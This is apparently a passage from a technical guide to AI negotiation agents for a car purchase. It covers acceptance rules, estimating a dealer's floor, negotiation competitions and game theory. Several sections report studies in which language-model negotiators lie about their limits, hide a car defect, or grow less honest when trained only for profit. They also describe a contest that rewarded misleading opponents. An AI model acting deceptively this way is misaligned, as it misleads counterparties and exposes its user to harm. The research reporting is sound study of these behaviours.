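| 3 | 0.702 | 8,597 | 9,160 |
| 2 | 0.635 | 8,730 | 9,040 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 8,960 | 8,920 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 9,600 | 8,800 |

Baarslag and Hindriks give failure a value of zero, which makes the first three continuation values 0.5, 0.625 and 0.695. So the other car adds 0.02 when one offer is left, but less than 0.01 when three are left, because the agent is then less likely to need it.

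The agent gets a decent result by accepting 8,920 dollars with one offer still to come, but its beliefs are badly wrong for this dealer. The dealer's floor is 8,800, so it will never ask for 8,730 or 8,597. If the dealer had dropped straight to 8,800 at *t* = 0.7, the agent would have refused the best price it could ever get, and refused it again at *t* = 0.8. Another customer could have bought the car in the meantime. At *t* = 0.9 the agent instead undervalues continuing. It estimates the value at 0.52, but the dealer's next offer is 8,800, which is worth 0.6.

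Treating offers as random fits negotiations with several terms better. The other side often has many packages that it values equally, and it doesn't know which of them suits the agent best. In the 2011 ANAC competition, only a quarter of the moves gave the recipient something better than the previous offer. If the dealer varied the warranty and delivery date along with the price, the agent might well get its best offer halfway through. Instead of assuming that the offers' utilities are evenly spread, the agent could use the actual distribution of its own utilities over all the packages.

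Against an opponent that made random offers, the optimal rule beat every agent from the 2010 and 2011 competitions, averaging about 0.86 with 10 offers and 0.98 with 100. Its advantage over the best fixed threshold was larger when there were few offers. With two offers, the optimal rule averaged 0.625 and the threshold 0.593, while with 100 they averaged 0.981 and 0.969. A car negotiation with about ten turns is closer to the two-offer case.

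### Using the dealer's trend

Against an opponent that concedes over time, the agent can use a different range for each remaining offer. Suppose that at *t* = 0.8 the buyer's agent has noticed the steady cuts of 120 dollars. It expects the next price to be between 8,820 and 9,020, and the last one between 8,700 and 8,900. The final offer is then worth 0.6 on average, the same as a price of 8,800. The next offer is worth at most 0.59, so the agent should plan to refuse it and wait for the last one. It then gets the car for 8,800 and saves the buyer the full 800 dollars.

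That plan relies on the forecast. Baarslag and Hindriks tested their rule in six scenarios against opponents that conceded on time-based schedules. They predicted the opponent's future offers with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each forecast is. The plain version did poorly because the forecasts used only the best offer from each period. They therefore overestimated how far the opponents would concede, and the agent held out for too much.

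A cruder version treated every value between zero and a high estimate of the best possible offer as equally likely. It did significantly better than all the competition agents. An ordinary Boulware agent also did surprisingly well because it waited for these opponents to concede, but it missed some good early offers.

The forecasts also assume that the opponent's offers don't depend on what the agent does. A real dealer may stop cutting its price if the buyer's agent refuses every offer without making any concessions.

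### Comparing the offer with a counteroffer

The optimal-stopping calculation covers only the offers the agent receives. But when the agent refuses an offer, it usually makes a counteroffer, which the dealer may accept. Three of the freight-market programs that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested account for this. Each finds the counteroffer with the highest expected utility, then accepts the incoming offer if its utility is at least as high.

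Suppose the dealer has asked for 8,920 dollars and the best counteroffer is 8,850. If the dealer refuses that, the agent estimates that the buyer will pay 9,000 on average, allowing for the chance of having to buy the other car. Compared with accepting 8,920, the counteroffer saves the buyer 70 dollars if the dealer accepts it and costs an average of 80 if the dealer refuses, so it is worth making only if the dealer is more than 53% likely to accept it.

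The agent should use the same estimate to decide what to offer and what to accept. This also resolves a conflict between AC-next and the dealer's trend. Under AC-next, the Boulware agent accepts 8,920 at *t* = 0.9 because it was about to offer 8,945, while the trend suggests waiting for 8,800. But if waiting is worth more than accepting 8,920, the agent shouldn't be about to offer 8,945 either.

A simpler rule from the same tournament doesn't predict the dealer's behaviour. It scores prices from 0 at the walk-away price to 1 at the target. To estimate the value of continuing, it averages the scores of the current offer and the agent's own last offer, then multiplies by the square root of the share of time remaining. (The full version also adjusts for how the agent's other negotiations are going.) At *t* = 0.8, the car buyer's agent would score the dealer's offer of 9,040 at 0.35 and the value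 of continuing at 0.26, so it would accept. It would pay 120 dollars more than under AC-next because the formula lowers the value of continuing as time passes, even if the dealer is still cutting its price.

The tournament's most basic agent compares each offer with a threshold that falls over time. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues say the threshold falls slowly at first, but with the exponent they list, it falls fastest at the start. If the car buyer's threshold fell this way from the target to the walk-away price, the agent would accept 9,280 at *t* = 0.6.

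### The risk of waiting for the last offer

Waiting for the steady dealer's final price is best only if that price arrives. At *t* = 0.9, the agent can accept 8,920 dollars and save the buyer 680. If it waits and the dealer asks for 8,800, the buyer saves 800. If the dealer sells the car or the connection fails first, the buyer saves nothing. Waiting risks 680 dollars to gain another 120, so the agent should accept if it thinks there is more than a 15% chance that the last offer won't come.

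The risk is harder to judge when the deadline is set in clock time instead of turns, because the agent can't tell which offer will be the last. Baarslag and colleagues note that this makes an optimal rule difficult to find, and they describe their own approach as a heuristic.

Rejecting an offer to make a counteroffer is risky too, even if the counteroffer is above the dealer's floor. In *TERMS-Bench*, the simulated seller never accepts a price below its limit, but it may refuse one above it. Its willingness to accept depends partly on the deadline, whose effect grows over the later part of the negotiation. Some simulated sellers also become less willing to accept after the buyer makes a large concession. The Boulware agent raises its offer by 421 dollars between *t* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.9, which could lead such a seller to hold out for more.

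If the agent is certain that it has received the last offer, it should accept any price better than the buyer's alternative. At *t* = 1, that means anything below 9,600 dollars. A dealer that knew this limit could ask for 9,590 at the last moment and leave the buyer with a saving of 10 dollars.

### Learning when to accept

Researchers have also trained agents to decide whether to accept an offer. Razeghi, Yavuz and Aydoğan (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning for acceptance strategy in bilateral negotiations*, argue that a rule based only on the deadline may work in some settings but not in others. Their agent learned from the rewards it got after accepting an offer or making a counteroffer, and it performed better with practice.

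*Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows why it is hard for an agent to learn when to accept an offer. Its agent has a separate neural network that takes in the opponent's latest offer and the time, and then accepts or refuses. A deal was worth up to 6 points, and the agent lost 1 point if it failed to agree within 20 rounds. Against an opponent that conceded steadily, the agent learned that waiting brought better offers, so it waited longer and longer until it ran past the deadline and received the penalty. It ended up accepting somewhat before the best moment, especially against opponents that made most of their concessions early, since waiting longer gained little.

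When deals lost value over time, the agent's timing was least accurate where mistakes mattered relatively little. If a deal with the steady opponent loses 15% of its value each round, the best time to accept is around round 6. If it loses 5%, the best time is near the deadline, but the value changes fairly slowly after round 10. The agent's timing was furthest off in the 5% case.

Other researchers have trained agents whose decisions are easier to inspect or that choose from more actions. The agent in *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* learns both a threshold that changes during the negotiation and the settings of an acceptance rule that uses it. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation* (2020), a buyer's agent learns whether to accept, make a counteroffer, ask the seller to reserve an offer, or leave. It treats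 this choice as classification and calculates a price only for a counteroffer. The agent gets a reward after every action, which speeds up learning.

The freight tournament is an unusually clear test of a learned acceptance condition because two of its agents used the same trained model to make offers. One used the square-root rule to decide whether to accept, while the other used a classifier, a program trained on practice negotiations to predict whether to accept. The table shows their average earnings in dollars. Sellers' earnings are measured against the route's reference price, and buyers' earnings are their profit.

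| Role and market | Square-root rule | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Seller, balanced market | 46 | 99 |
| Seller, sellers scarce | 61 | 112 |
| Seller, buyers scarce | 60 | 65 |
| Buyer, balanced market | 1,064 | 1,039 |
| Buyer, sellers scarce | 892 | 852 |
| Buyer, buyers scarce | 1,110 | 1,241 |

In the balanced market, the classifier roughly doubled the seller's earnings, even though the seller found a match in 79% of negotiations instead of 89%. None of the differences was statistically significant for buyers. These results therefore provide little evidence that a consumer's agent needs a learned acceptance condition, though a firm's agent may benefit from one.

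Learned agents don't always learn when to accept an offer. Sengupta and colleagues, for example, used AC-combi with their trained bidding strategies. The two reinforcement-learning agents in the freight tournament accepted any offer that was within their limit and at least as good as the deal they were currently aiming for, which amounts to AC-next.

### One turn from start to finish

A car buyer's agent could handle each incoming offer as follows:

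1. It checks the offer against the user's limit, in ordinary code that no later step can override.
2. It compares the offer with the value of continuing. If it has a reasonable forecast of the dealer's offers, it can use the expected value of its best counteroffer. Otherwise, it can use AC-next with a small margin.
3. It checks how much time is left and how likely another offer is. If this may be the last offer, it accepts anything better than the outside option. Shortly before that point, it can relax its rule as AC-combi does.
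4. It accepts, makes a counteroffer, asks the user or walks away.

At *t* = 0.4, the dealer's offer of 9,520 dollars passes the first check, but the agent was about to offer 8,016 and has plenty of time, so it makes that offer instead of accepting. At *t* = 0.9, the dealer asks for 8,920, which is less than the 8,945 the agent was about to offer, so the agent accepts. A more patient agent that relied on its forecast might wait for 8,800.

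The time check has to include the agent's own delays. In the freight tournament, one large language model took about 92 seconds per reply on the researchers' computer, and the limit was 90 seconds. It reached a deal in only 2.5% of its negotiations.

The agent may also need the user's approval before it accepts. Under the mandate described earlier, it could accept 8,920 on its own but would have to ask about 9,040. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent's acceptance stays tentative until the user approves the exact deal. In one session, the agent agreed to give the other side 43 dollars and keep 57, then showed the user those terms and asked for approval. This step prevents misunderstandings, but the agent must leave the user enough time to answer before the deadline.

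Some offers can't be accepted yet because they don't bind the seller. *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* describes an agent that uses separate thresholds for binding and non-binding offers. If a non-binding offer meets its threshold, the agent sends back the same terms as an offer that the other side can formally accept. If the dealer's chatbot said it could "probably do 8,900", the buyer's agent could reply with a formal offer of 8,900.

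Finally, an acceptance has to follow the protocol's rules. A smaller language model in the freight tournament tried to accept a price of $3,022.19 but included the amount in its message, and the rules allowed amounts only in new offers. It sent the same invalid message three times and lost the deal.

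## Estimating the firm's limit and concealing the user's

A dealer that knew the buyer would pay up to 9,600 dollars could hold out for 9,590, and a buyer's agent that knew the dealer would accept as little as 8,800 could hold out for 8,810. Learning the other side's limit is worth nearly 800 dollars to either side, as long as its own limit stays hidden.

Most other private information is less dangerous to share than the buyer's limit, which a dealer can use mostly to charge more. For example, a dealer that knows how much the buyer values a warranty can put together a package that is better for both of them.

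*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for their users, measured how revealing a user's limit affects the deal. A carefully written rule-based agent achieved an average surplus of 0.70, on a scale where 0 means a deal exactly at the user's limit. When the researchers had it state that limit in a single sentence, without changing its strategy, every agreement was exactly at the limit and the surplus fell to 0.

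### A game of sealed offers

In 1983 the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed what happens when both sides hide their limits. In their game, the buyer and the seller each write down one price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no deal. Each side knows its own limit but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

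In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. This game has several, and the best known is linear. If *v* is the buyer's limit and *c* is the seller's:

buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

seller's ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

In the car example, 0 stands for 8,000 dollars and 1 for 10,000. The buyer's limit of 9,600 is 0.8, so the buyer's agent bids 0.617, or 9,233 dollars. The dealer's floor of 8,800 is 0.4, so the dealer's agent asks for 9,033. They trade at 9,133.

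The buyer's agent bids 367 dollars below its limit because a lower bid makes each deal cheaper, even though it loses some deals. When the dealer follows its formula, its ask is equally likely to be anywhere from 8,500 to 9,833, which gives the buyer's agent these choices:

| Bid | Chance of a deal | Average price | Average saving per deal | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,600 | 82.5% | 9,325 | 275 | 227 |
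| 9,233 | 55% | 9,050 | 550 | 303 |
| 9,000 | 37.5% | 8,875 | 725 | 272 |

Since both sides shade their prices, they trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, or 500 dollars here. A dealer with a floor of 9,200 would ask for 9,300, and the buyer's bid of 9,233 would fall short. The buyer would then get the other car for 9,600, although any price between 9,200 and 9,600 would have suited both sides. Over all possible limits, 44% of worthwhile trades fail this way. These trades offer the smallest gains, so the two sides lose only 16% of the total gains.

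Better rules can't solve the problem completely. Also in 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no set of rules can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's, unless an outsider subsidises the trade or the rules force someone to take part at an expected loss. This holds when the two limits are private and independent and come from overlapping ranges, so that neither side can be sure a worthwhile deal exists. Extra rounds, messages or a mediator don't change the result. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that, for evenly spread limits like these, no rules produce larger average gains than the linear equilibrium.

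Two well-designed agents will therefore sometimes fail to reach a deal that both sides would have wanted, so a failed negotiation isn't proof of a bad agent. An agent designed to avoid every such failure would probably pay too much in its other negotiations.

The theorem doesn't apply if both sides know a price that is certain to suit them both. If dealers' floors were always below 9,200 and buyers' limits always above it, the agents could trade at 9,200 every time.

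### Reading the dealer's concessions

When a negotiation has several rounds, the dealer's own offers are the agent's best evidence of the dealer's floor. Once the dealer has asked for 9,640, its floor can't be higher than that, unless its agent has made a mistake. A refusal is much weaker evidence, because a dealer may turn down a price above its floor in the hope of getting more.

To estimate the floor more closely, the agent has to assume something about how the dealer concedes. Suppose the dealer asks for 10,000 at *t* = 0 and 9,640 at *t* = 0.3, and will reach its floor at the deadline. Here is what those two prices imply under three assumptions:

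| The dealer's concession grows with | Implied floor | Expected price at *t* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of time | 9,343 | 9,491 |
| Time | 8,800 | 9,280 |
| The square of time | 6,000 | 8,560 |

The same two offers are consistent with floors more than 3,000 dollars apart. A third price, at *t* = 0.6, would show which of the three curves fits best, but it wouldn't establish the dealer's floor. The dealer's agent might be copying the buyer's concessions, or it might plan to stop at 9,000 dollars even though it could accept 200 dollars less.

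A patient dealer reveals even less. On the Boulware schedule with β = 0.2, it would have cut its price by only 3 dollars at *t* = 0.3 and by 38 dollars at *t* = 0.5. If its agent rounded the 38-dollar cut to 50, even a buyer's agent that knew the exact formula would estimate the floor at 8,400 dollars instead of 8,800.

*Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a popular method by Zeng and Sycara that uses data from past negotiations and Bayes' rule to estimate the other side's limit. Suppose the buyer's agent thinks the dealer's floor is equally likely to be 8,400, 8,800 or 9,200 dollars, and past sales show that dealers at this stage ask about 9% more than their floor. The agent would then expect an asking price of 9,156, 9,592 or 10,028, respectively. The actual price of 9,640 is closest to the second. If prices typically vary by about 300 dollars around the expected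 figure, the probability that the floor is 8,800 rises from 33% to 58%.

This estimate depends on the accuracy of the 9% figure. If dealers of this kind ask 5% more than their floor, a price of 9,640 implies a floor of about 9,180. Later researchers have added regression and neural networks to such methods, but *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* identifies reliance on assumptions about the setting as the main weakness of the best-performing models.

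The agent also has to allow for uncertainty in its estimate. Suppose it has one offer left and thinks the floor is equally likely to be 8,700, 8,800, 8,900 or 9,000 dollars. An offer of 8,850, the average, would succeed only half the time, for an expected saving of 375 dollars. An offer of 9,000 would always succeed and save 600 dollars. Because the agent would lose so much if its offer failed, it should offer the top of its range.

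The dealer's agent can make the same calculations about the buyer. A buyer's agent that follows the linear schedule offers 8,000, then 8,160, then 8,320. A dealer's agent that recognises the pattern can extend it to the deadline and arrive at the buyer's limit of 9,600. The buyer's agent can hide the limit better by conceding late, or by planning a final offer well below it, as agents that calculate their offers from beliefs about the dealer often do. Small random changes to each offer also help, but they don't hide a steady trend for long.

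### Guessing limits in the 2024 competition

The Automated Negotiation League (ANL) made this the main problem of its 2024 contest. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024* (2023), each agent knew its opponent's utility function but not the opponent's reservation value. In the simplest scenarios, the agents divided a pie, and in others, one side's gain could be larger or smaller than the other's loss. An agent's score was its utility from the deal, or its reservation value if the negotiation failed.

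Twenty-one teams entered the competition, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025) in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results*. Negotiations lasted between 10 and 10,000 rounds. The table combines the paper's account of the teams' methods with the finalists' scores from ANAC. The Nash score measures how close an agent's deals came to the Nash solution.

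| Agent | How it estimated the opponent's limit | Individual score | Rank among ten finalists | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shochan | Not specified | 0.4051 | 1 | 0.8847 |
| UOAgent | Not specified | 0.4038 | 2 | 0.8668 |
| AgentRenting2024 | Neural network | 0.3939 | 3 | 0.8654 |
| NayesianNice | Bayesian learning | 0.3328 | 7 | 0.8782 |
| CARCAgent | Curve fitting and linear regression | 0.3130 | 8 | 0.8809 |

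CARCAgent and NayesianNice had the second- and third-best Nash scores, so they reached balanced deals but got less for themselves than the leaders did. The agents differed in how they bid and accepted offers as well as in how they estimated limits, so the scores don't show that a neural network estimates limits best.

Most agents made no real concessions until the last moment. Deals kept their full value over time, so the rules didn't penalise waiting. Waiting also hides an agent's limit, and if most opponents wait, a curve-fitting method has few concessions from which to estimate their limits.

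Shochan won both categories by being more flexible, taking account of the type of scenario as well as the opponent's behaviour. Where its concessions benefited the opponent more, it conceded gradually and looked for common ground instead of waiting for the deadline. It led UOAgent by only 0.0013.

### A prize for misleading the opponent

The 2026 league rewarded agents for deception. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) illustrates this with Anna and Bart dividing a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best. If Anna pretends that bananas are her favourite too, she can "give them up" in return for the apples and cherries. Bart thinks she has made a sacrifice, but she gets the two fruits she wanted most. Similarly, a car buyer's agent could pretend that the buyer needs the car this week, then agree to wait a month in return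 for a lower price.

In the contest, each agent knew its own utility function and reservation value but neither of its opponent's. Its score had two parts:

score = (utility of the deal − reservation value) / (best possible utility − reservation value) + own accuracy / (own accuracy + opponent's accuracy)

The first part of the score rewards a good deal. The second divides one extra point between the agents according to how accurately each has estimated the other's utility function, so an agent can gain from understanding its opponent as well as from misleading it. An agent with no estimate gets none of the extra point. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and is calculated from the Kendall rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same deals. If there are no ties, accuracy equals the share of pairs of deals that the estimate puts in the right order.

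Suppose the car buyer's agent agrees on the $9,300 package with a warranty, and this package has a utility of 0.51 for the buyer. The buyer's reservation value is 0.12, so the first part of the agent's score is 0.39 / 0.88, or 0.44. If the agent correctly predicts the dealer's ranking for 80% of pairs, while the dealer's agent correctly predicts the buyer's ranking for only 40%, the buyer's agent also gets 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67, of the extra point. Its total score is 1.11.

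If the buyer's agent had been open about its preferences and the dealer's agent had ranked every pair correctly, the same deal would have scored 0.89. The buyer's agent would have needed a price about 650 dollars lower to make up the difference. But a real user receives only the deal, so an agent built to win this contest may mislead its opponent more than is useful to a consumer. Misleading the dealer could even harm the consumer, because a dealer that thinks the buyer cares mainly about delivery may never offer the warranty.

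The extra point also depended only on the utility function. Hiding the reservation value earned nothing directly, but it could lead to a better deal.

The organisers announced the winners on 20 August 2026, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026). The closing leaderboard comes from tournaments held during the season and isn't the official result. ChangAgent was first on the leaderboard with 5,154 points, followed by AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092 and Snake with 5,020. Snake wasn't among the 32 teams listed for the official competition.

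ANAC's *Tournament 19190 Results* shows that the two leading agents were close. ChangAgent came first in three of five late tournaments and AgentNexus_2.0 in the other two. In the last tournament, their scores varied by about 2,000 points from one negotiation to the next, so a gap of 62 points over 1,280 negotiations each could easily be chance. The leaderboard gives only total scores, so it cannot show whether the best deceivers also got the best deals.

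### Honesty and credulity in language models

Agents that only exchange offers can mislead each other only through those offers, but language-model agents can also make claims. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied how honest such agents are and how readily they believe each other in *Used Car Salesbots?*. The agents in the main experiments traded cheap groceries such as rice and canned tuna.

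The game was a version of Chatterjee and Samuelson's with up to six rounds. In each round, both agents sent a price and a message at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Sometimes both agents knew both limits, sometimes only one did, and sometimes each knew only its own. Five models each played 80 games per condition against copies of themselves.

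An agent that knows both limits should have an advantage. Instead, the uninformed side got more of the gains with every model:

| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller knew both limits | Buyer's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.318 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.694 | 0.351 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.661 | 0.369 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.583 | 0.345 |

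Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent made ambitious offers because it didn't know what was realistic, and that the informed agent then moved towards those offers. Elsewhere they attribute the uneven prices to credulous agents making concessions, but that would have favoured the informed side, and the uninformed side got the better prices.

This doesn't make it safe for a consumer's agent to reveal its limit. The models made poor use of the information they had, but a firm could easily write ordinary code that never goes below the consumer's limit once the firm has learned it. Stronger models have also come out since.

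Between 97.5% and 100% of the games ended in a deal for every model and condition. The buyer's limit came from a range entirely above the seller's, so the agents never faced the uncertainty in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about whether a profitable trade exists. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) draws both limits from the same range in its own bargaining test, but the markets it reports also all have room for a profitable trade, which real dealers and buyers can't count on.

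GPT-5.2 rated each conversation for honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. Agents that knew both limits averaged 1.01 to 1.26. In one game, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed that its floor was about a dollar higher than it was, a large lie about an item worth a few dollars. On a similar scale for credulity, where 2 meant evaluating claims critically, the uninformed agents averaged 2.25 to 2.69. They were more sceptical when neither side knew the other's limit.

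The models' average earnings differed by only about 0.01, even though some were noticeably less honest than others. This comparison can't show whether lying helps a negotiator, because each model bargained with its own copy. Whatever one copy gained by lying, the other lost, so their average would be close to half the gains from trade however much they lied.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it only for its share of the gains. When trained as a buyer, it lowered prices by about 45% of the distance between the two limits, which would be 360 dollars for the car, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. As a seller, it raised prices by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. With one method, the average price was higher than the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

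The researchers hadn't rewarded deception, so a company that trains an agent only to save its users money could accidentally end up with a dishonest one. But the higher earnings didn't necessarily come from lies. In one example from a model trained in both roles, the messages were almost as bland as before training, and the main change was much more aggressive offers.

### Withholding, bluffing and lying

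An agent can refuse to discuss the user's limit with almost no harm to the user, because the dealer expects this and does the same. But the agent has to refuse every time. Suppose the dealer asks whether the buyer would go above 9,000 dollars. If the agent answered truthfully whenever the answer was no and declined whenever it was yes, declining would reveal that the answer was yes. Language-model buyers sometimes reveal their budget without being asked, so the safest design may be to keep the limit out of the part of the agent that writes messages.

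The agent might go further and bluff, telling the dealer that 9,000 dollars is the most the buyer can pay. Suppose the agent would otherwise expect to settle at 9,200 and save the buyer 400. If the dealer believes the bluff and is willing to sell at 9,000, the buyer saves 600. If the dealer believes it but can't go that low, it may end the negotiation, and the buyer saves nothing. The bluff is then worthwhile only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of working.

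If the buyer's agent says its limit is 9,000 and then offers more, the dealer has good reason to ignore its next claim. A dealer's agent that receives "this is my limit" from hundreds of buyers may ignore it from the start. The buyer's agent can get much of the same effect without lying by not offering more than 9,000 for a while.

A false claim about facts can be more persuasive. If the agent says that another dealer has offered an equally good car for 8,900, this dealer has a specific price to beat. But it can also ask to see the quote, and because the agents negotiate in writing, there may be a complete record of the lie.

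The law often treats an invented rival offer more seriously than a bluff about one's limit. Under the commentary to the American Bar Association's rules for lawyers, statements about what a party would accept in a settlement ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. Those rules don't govern car buyers, but they reflect a common view that people expect some bluffing about limits. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), however, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly made up a competing offer to get a higher rent. A buyer who invents a quote could face a similar claim, and the dealer would probably blame the user, not the software.

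Consumer law mostly restricts the firm. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers traders' misleading omissions as well as their false statements. A dealer can generally keep its lowest price secret, but hiding a serious fault in the car can break these laws.

In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), every seller model withheld information about a transmission problem when disclosing it threatened the model's goal in the negotiation. A monitoring model flagged between 83 and 179 deceptions per 100 negotiations, depending on which models were bargaining. Larger models weren't consistently more deceptive.

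With a seller that behaves like this, a consumer's agent would do better to ask for an inspection report and make the deal conditional on it than to lie, even if one could argue that it should be free to lie. An invented quote doesn't protect the buyer from a bad transmission. The user may also not want anyone to lie for them, and may never read the messages sent in their name. A sensible default is for the agent to keep its limit secret, bargain hard through its offers and make no false statements. An agent that did this would score about 2 on the scale that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used, well above the informed agents they tested.

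### Disclosure that the other side can check

Sometimes the buyer benefits from telling the truth. If the other car cost 9,000 dollars instead of 9,600, the buyer's agent should tell this dealer, because the dealer would have to go below 9,000 to make the sale. But an agent with no such offer could say the same thing, so the dealer may not believe it.

A quote digitally signed by the other seller would solve this. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) uses the term partial verification for cases where an agent can hide something it has but can't fake something it lacks. A buyer with signed quotes for 9,000 and 9,600 could show only the lower one. But if showing quotes became routine, a dealer might conclude that a buyer who showed none had no good alternative.

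The agent should probably not reveal the actual quote of 9,600. The steady dealer drops to 8,920 without seeing it, and showing it would suggest that the buyer might pay 9,590.

Firms can also offer proof of how they set their prices. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent that promises to leave the buyer a certain share of the product's value, and a buyer's agent that insists on a certain share. The two can fail to trade even if they want the same split. Suppose a car dealer's agent and a buyer's agent both use a share of 5%. The dealer's agent estimates that the car is worth 10,000 dollars to this buyer, so it asks for 9,500. The buyer's agent estimates 9,600, so it will pay no more than 9,120. Proof that the dealer followed its rule wouldn't help, because the two agents disagree about the value.

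Xie therefore separates evidence about the seller's information from evidence about its conduct. A dealer could prove that its data pointed to a high value for this buyer, which might justify a higher price. It could instead prove that it set the price by the rule it had promised to follow, which would protect the buyer from a hidden attempt to charge more, though neither proof would show what the car is really worth.

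Proof of conduct can make both sides less defensive. In one of Xie's numerical examples, proof leads the seller to commit to a lower price instead of keeping the freedom to charge high ones, and the buyer's minimum demand falls from 25% of the estimated value to 5%. The seller's payoff rises from 0.854 to 1.099 before subtracting the cost of providing the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so they don't indicate how often it would. In the model, sellers may also provide too much verification because it helps them get more out of buyers.

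The buyer's agent could use a similar method to prove something about its limit without revealing the limit itself. Xie suggests that the agent could commit to a price cap in advance, and a protocol could then check whether an offer exceeds it. But each answer would reveal something about the cap, and a dealer that could test prices freely could narrow a 2,000-dollar range to less than 8 dollars in eight checks. The protocol would have to limit the number of checks or give only approximate answers.

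More ambitiously, both agents could share their secrets with a program that neither side can look inside. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes running the agents in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps data private even while processing it. If the hardware is secure, each side learns only what the outcome reveals. For the car, the program could set the price halfway between the two limits, at 9,200.

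The agreed price can still reveal a lot about the user's limit. A dealer that knows the rule and its own floor of 8,800 could work out from a price of 9,200 that the buyer had entered 9,600. This matters mainly to a user who will negotiate with the same firm again.

The hardware also can't ensure that users enter their true limits. A buyer who entered 9,233 instead of 9,600 would get a better price whenever the deal still went through, and the dealer has the same reason to overstate its floor. They would again be playing Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, in which some worthwhile deals fail. To avoid that, the program would need evidence of the true limits, such as the signed quote for the other car.

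## Bargaining with several sellers and knowing when to walk away

So far, the buyer's alternative has been another car at a fixed price of 9,600 dollars. Now suppose the agent is bargaining with two dealers, A and B, over equally good cars. It thinks there is a 50% chance that B will settle at 9,200. If B doesn't, the buyer can still get the other car for 9,600. Without A, the buyer would therefore pay on average:

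0.5 × 9,200 + 0.5 × 9,600 = 9,400

A risk-neutral buyer, who cares only about the average, should pay A no more than 9,400 dollars. The walk-away price has fallen by 200 dollars and the reservation value has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, even though B has not yet agreed to anything. A buyer who could barely afford 9,600 dollars might reasonably pay A a little more than 9,400 to avoid the risk.

The walk-away price with A then changes as the agent learns more. If B agrees to 9,200, it falls to 9,200. If B sells its car to someone else, it goes back up to 9,600. If both dealers use the same pricing software and A turns out to be stubborn, B probably will be too. Cutting B's chance of settling from 50% to 30% raises the walk-away price to 9,480.

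*A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) shows how to plan the best offers for a fixed reservation value and leaves uncertain alternatives, like dealer B, for future work. With one offer left, the agent can use the average of the uncertain alternative as its reservation value. Under the beliefs in the earlier example, its best final offer to A falls from 8,800 to 8,700.

The 9,400 limit assumes that the buyer has to answer A before hearing from B. Suppose A's final price is 9,350. The agent should accept if it must answer now. But if A holds the offer open until B replies, the buyer pays 9,200 half the time and 9,350 otherwise, for an average of 9,275. That is 75 dollars less than accepting now, so the agent should ask A to hold the offer open.

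### One after another, or all at once

Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, in *A Survey on One-To-Many Negotiation*, call bargaining sequential when an agent deals with its opponents one after another and concurrent when it deals with several at once.

To compare the two, suppose each dealer's floor is equally likely to be anywhere from 8,800 to 9,800 dollars, whatever the others' floors are. The agent makes each dealer one take-it-or-leave-it offer and buys the other car for 9,600 if they all refuse. The first four columns below are for offers sent at the same time.

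| Dealers | Best offer to each | Chance of a deal | Chance of two or more acceptances | Average saving, all at once | Average saving, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,200 | 40% | 0% | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 9,152 | 58% | 12% | 260 | 262 |
| 4 | 9,087 | 74% | 33% | 380 | 389 |

With more dealers, the agent can offer each one less, because it no longer depends on any one of them. When it approaches four dealers in turn, it offers 9,033, 9,069, 9,120 and 9,200. Its walk-away price also rises, from 9,265 with the first dealer to 9,600 with the last, because fewer dealers remain.

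Sequential bargaining saves slightly more here, and the agent never ends up with two acceptances. But with four dealers it takes about 2.7 rounds of offers on average instead of one, and the example assumes nobody else buys any of the cars in the meantime.

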